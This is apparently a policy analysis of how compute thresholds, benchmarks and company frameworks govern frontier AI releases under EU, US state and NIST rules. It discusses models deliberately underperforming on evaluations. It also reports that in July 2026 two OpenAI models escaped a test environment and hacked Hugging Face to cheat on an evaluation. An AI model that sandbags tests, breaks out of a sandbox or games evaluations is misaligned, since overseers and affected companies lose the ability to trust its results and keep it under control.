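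Compute may no longer be a good proxy. Recital 111, an explanatory passage in the Act, calls for thresholds and benchmarks that are "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and risks, which psychologists would call predictive validity. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code for these models assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would face the extra duties, and warned that hundreds of models might cross the compute threshold within a few years. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably cross it within months and that the European Commission had not committed to an update. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has the original figure.

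*Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's research centre, proposes identifying the most capable models from their benchmark scores. It would use principal components analysis, which condenses many correlated scores into a few numbers. Kearns's results suggest that the first of these numbers might largely reflect a model's size. The method could still catch a small model that better training had made very capable, which a compute threshold would miss. Developers who wanted to avoid the extra duties would then have a reason to do badly on the chosen benchmarks, though those that also advertise their scores would have a reason to do well.

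### Harmonised standards

Unlike the compute threshold, which creates a presumption against the provider, harmonised standards create one in the provider's favour. These are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Under the Future of Life Institute's *Article 40*, a system that meets such a standard "shall be presumed to be in conformity" with the legal requirements that the standard covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that public authorities then bear the burden of disproving conformity.

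The Commission has asked for standards in ten areas, including accuracy and robustness. Suppose one standard required software that screens job applications to reach a certain accuracy on a specified test. A developer whose product passed would have met part of what is required for the product to be presumed lawful. If the test questions later leaked, the presumption would stand until an authority discovered the leak and made its case.

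This hasn't happened with general-purpose models. The standards under development cover "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, and the first was expected to appear in 2026, according to the FAQ. Each standard creates a presumption only after the Commission reviews it and lists it in the EU's Official Journal.

### What the Code of Practice requires

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce those risks. Until there is a harmonised standard, a provider can rely on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that it complies. The Code is voluntary, and signing it does not create a presumption of compliance. A provider that doesn't sign has to show compliance in some other way.

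The Code's safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists benchmarks among its examples of evaluation methods, along with red-teaming, simulations and human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous. Companies that sign the Code must also do some open-ended testing for unexpected abilities. They must collect information from sources other than model tests, such as incident records, expert interviews or a review of the training data.

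The company uses all this to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* contrasts this with the usual practice of only comparing test results with capability thresholds. If a model gets 70% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, a company would usually check only whether 70% is over its limit. Under the Code, it also has to consider who might misuse the model, how much it would help them, and how many people they could hurt.

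Companies must define measurable tiers of risk in advance, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. They then judge whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin in case the tests missed some of what the model can do. They may "only proceed" if they find the risks acceptable. This rule is strict, but it depends on a judgement about risk instead of a score, and the company that wants to release the model both defines the tiers and makes the judgement.

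The Code requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Testers have to guard against a model that deliberately underperforms, and must match the skill and tools of the people who might misuse it. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is an appropriate time for testing most risks with most methods. The team also needs enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is. A test that overstates a dangerous ability is also faulty, but that error usually does less harm.

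Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it qualifies for an exemption or the company can't find an evaluator despite searching early. The company may not train on the inputs or outputs of evaluators' post-release test runs without permission, which helps preserve a check that nobody has optimised for. Before release, the company sends the EU's AI Office a report justifying its decision and describing the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. These conditions play the same role as defeaters in a safety case. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) adds that companies must assign four separate responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance.

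Benchmark scores come closest to deciding an outcome in the Code's exemption that lets a model skip the independent evaluation if it is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify, the model must score no higher than the earlier one on benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities, apart from a negligible margin of error or a minor gain that does not materially increase the risk. The company must also foresee no materially different way for the model to cause harm, and have no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has grown. Low scores are therefore not enough to qualify a model for the exemption, though a clearly higher score can rule it out.

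Suppose the new model is as capable as the old one and the company runs four benchmarks. If chance affects each result independently, the new model will score no higher than the old one on all four only about one time in 16. Some allowance for noise is therefore unavoidable, but a generous one would exempt models that are slightly more capable. The company again benefits from a low score, so the third condition matters a great deal because it lets other evidence count against the exemption.

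### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, developers of frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose models) must publish a transparency report before releasing one. The report must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing these risks. They send the state regular summaries of the risks from using models internally, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

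If a company reports that its model scored below its own limit on a test of bioweapons knowledge, California neither approves nor rejects the release. Officials and the public can use the result as information, but they may not see all the detail because companies can redact their frameworks to protect trade secrets and security. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that knew its model had deliberately underperformed would take a legal risk by presenting the low score as proof of safety.

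New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, after amendments in March 2026 that brought it close to the Californian law. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the original version required a safety protocol to "detail testing procedures". The amended version instead requires a framework describing, among other things, how the developer handles thresholds for catastrophic risk. The state's financial regulator gets broad powers to make further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so it could still require more information about testing.

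Neither law makes a score sufficient for release. But New York will require large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" their frameworks, in the words of the law firm Davis Polk. A company whose framework commits it to add safeguards whenever a model passes a certain test may therefore be breaking the law if a model passes and the company doesn't add them. In effect, the test has legal force because the company committed to act on the result. This requirement makes published commitments more credible, but it also gives companies a reason to write vague ones.

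Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). How much the audits add will depend on what the auditors do. An auditor who only checks that a company followed its framework could approve a decision based on a badly contaminated test, while one who reruns some of the tests has a fair chance of noticing the contamination.

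### Federal guidance on testing

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's compute threshold, but NIST publishes voluntary guidance. Its draft AI 800-2, from January 2026, covers how to choose a benchmark that fits the purpose of an evaluation, run it, and analyse and report the results. It complements AI 800-3, the guide to benchmark statistics, and the broader TEVV-Athlon framework of August 2026. A benchmark score does not authorise a model's release under any of the three.

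Guidance such as NIST's advice on benchmarks can acquire some legal weight. SB 53, as summarised by CalMatters, requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practice. A developer that ignores NIST's advice may therefore have to explain in public what it does instead.

### How companies use capability tests

The companies' own policies affect releases most directly. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares eight AI companies with the Code and lists published frameworks for five of them. Companies revise these frameworks often, but the 2025 versions from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic show three ways of using a test result to make a decision.

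The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework starts with automated tests of abilities such as helping to make biological weapons. Each test has an indicator threshold, a score at which the model may have become dangerous. If a model reaches the threshold, OpenAI can investigate further, for example with expert red-teaming or laboratory studies. A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the evidence and recommends whether to treat the model as having "High" capability. A model treated this way needs sufficient safeguards before release. The company's leadership makes the decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.

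Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 sets alert thresholds low enough to warn the company before a model reaches a critical capability level. In spring 2025, under an earlier version, Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks. Google judged that the model hadn't reached the critical level, but sped up its work on safeguards. When a model reaches a critical level, the company reviews a safety case before releasing the model publicly. In both companies' frameworks, a high score triggers more work, and then somebody makes a judgement.

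Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 required the company to show that a model was still below a dangerous level of capability. If it couldn't, it had to act as though the model had crossed that level. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether Anthropic had shown this. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the new version relies more on regular risk reports.

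The difference matters most when models saturate a test. Suppose a company thinks there is a 30% chance that its new model could seriously help someone make a weapon. A quick test flags 95% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones, so a flag raises the probability to 80%. A few years later, harmless models also know enough biology to do well, and the test flags 90% of them. A flag now raises the probability only from 30% to 31%.

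If safeguards are worth adding whenever the probability that a model has dangerous abilities is above 10%, the company should add them at 31% as well as at 80%. At 31%, the justification comes almost entirely from the company's initial estimate of 30%, because the test raised it by only one percentage point. Anthropic was in roughly this position in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out the relevant abilities, although it hadn't established that the model had them. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent two months later.

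Faulty tests need more care because the right response depends on whether the fault lowered or raised the score. A grader that rejects correct answers, as happened with SWE-bench, can make a model look less dangerous than it is. A company that finds such a fault should discard the result and test again. If leaked answers raised the score, the company may be adding safeguards to a harmless model, which wastes money and annoys users but can be corrected later.

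Under all three policies, employees or board members of the company that profits from the release decide whether it goes ahead. Outside evaluators may supply evidence but cannot veto the release.

### The instruments compared

| Instrument | What a test result or metric does | Who decides | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU compute threshold | The compute figure creates a presumption, and benchmark scores can help to rebut it | European Commission | In force |
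| EU designation under Annex XIII | Informs | European Commission | In force |
| EU harmonised standards | Meeting the standard creates a presumption in the provider's favour | Public authorities can disprove it | Work so far covers high-risk systems only |
| EU Code of Practice | Informs, but a clearly higher score can rule out an exemption | The company, which reports to the AI Office | Voluntary |
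| California SB 53 | Informs, through published summaries | The company | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Informs, but the company must keep to its own framework | The company | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Informs | The company, with annual audits from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| NIST guidance | Informs | Whoever uses the guidance | Voluntary |
| OpenAI framework (April 2025) | Triggers further study, then informs | Company leadership, on staff advice | Company policy |
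| Google DeepMind framework (September 2025) | Triggers a warning and further review | Internal governance bodies | Company policy |
| Anthropic policy (May 2025) | Failure to rule out danger leads to safeguards | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Rewritten in February 2026 |

### Who can rebut a presumption

A presumption gives companies certainty, because a developer planning a training run can calculate whether it will cross 10<sup>25</sup> operations but can't know how a committee would weigh seven criteria. Unlike a fixed rule, a presumption also leaves room for contrary evidence. That only helps if someone has the access to find the evidence and a reason to present it.

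The compute threshold does well on this point. Suppose that 100 models are over the line and 30 of them pose no systemic risk. Their providers have full access to the models and want to avoid the extra duties, so perhaps 24 of the 30 get an exemption. If the Commission also wrongly exempts 3 of the other 70, nine models end up in the wrong class, six harmless ones with unnecessary paperwork and three risky ones without the extra duties.

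With a harmonised standard, the people who know most have no reason to speak up. Suppose 100 products meet the standard, but 10 of them break the law in ways its tests miss. If an authority examines 20 products at random and detects four out of five faults, it will catch fewer than two of the 10 on average. The number of mistakes is about the same as before, but now they are all unlawful products that the law presumes to comply. If complaints and whistleblower reports made the faulty products three times as likely as the others to be examined, the authority would catch four on average.

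The Commission has had the power to demand documents, evaluate general-purpose models and fine their providers since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, but that the evaluation unit had 36 staff. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had recommended 100 for the AI Office's safety unit. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent these formal requests on 24 August and has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

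*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter from several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and a number of researchers. They argue that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves, and that the EU should be able to verify evaluation results. The signatories want stricter enforcement generally, but their description of the problem is fair. An official who can read a company's report but can't rerun its tests would find it hard to show that a low score came from weak testing.

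Evidence against a presumption of safety sometimes emerges without anyone looking for it. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. By November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent incidents and about how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. Such incidents can overturn the presumption, but only after some of the harm has happened.

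Another approach is to let a presumption expire, so that the company has to qualify for it again. The Code does this in a small way. If an earlier model loses its status as a safe reference, a company that relied on it has six months to find another or carry out the full assessment it had skipped. Similarly, the presumption a standard provides could lapse after two years or as soon as the standard's test questions leak. Companies would have less certainty and more testing to pay for, but an authority with 36 staff would no longer have to find every outdated test itself.
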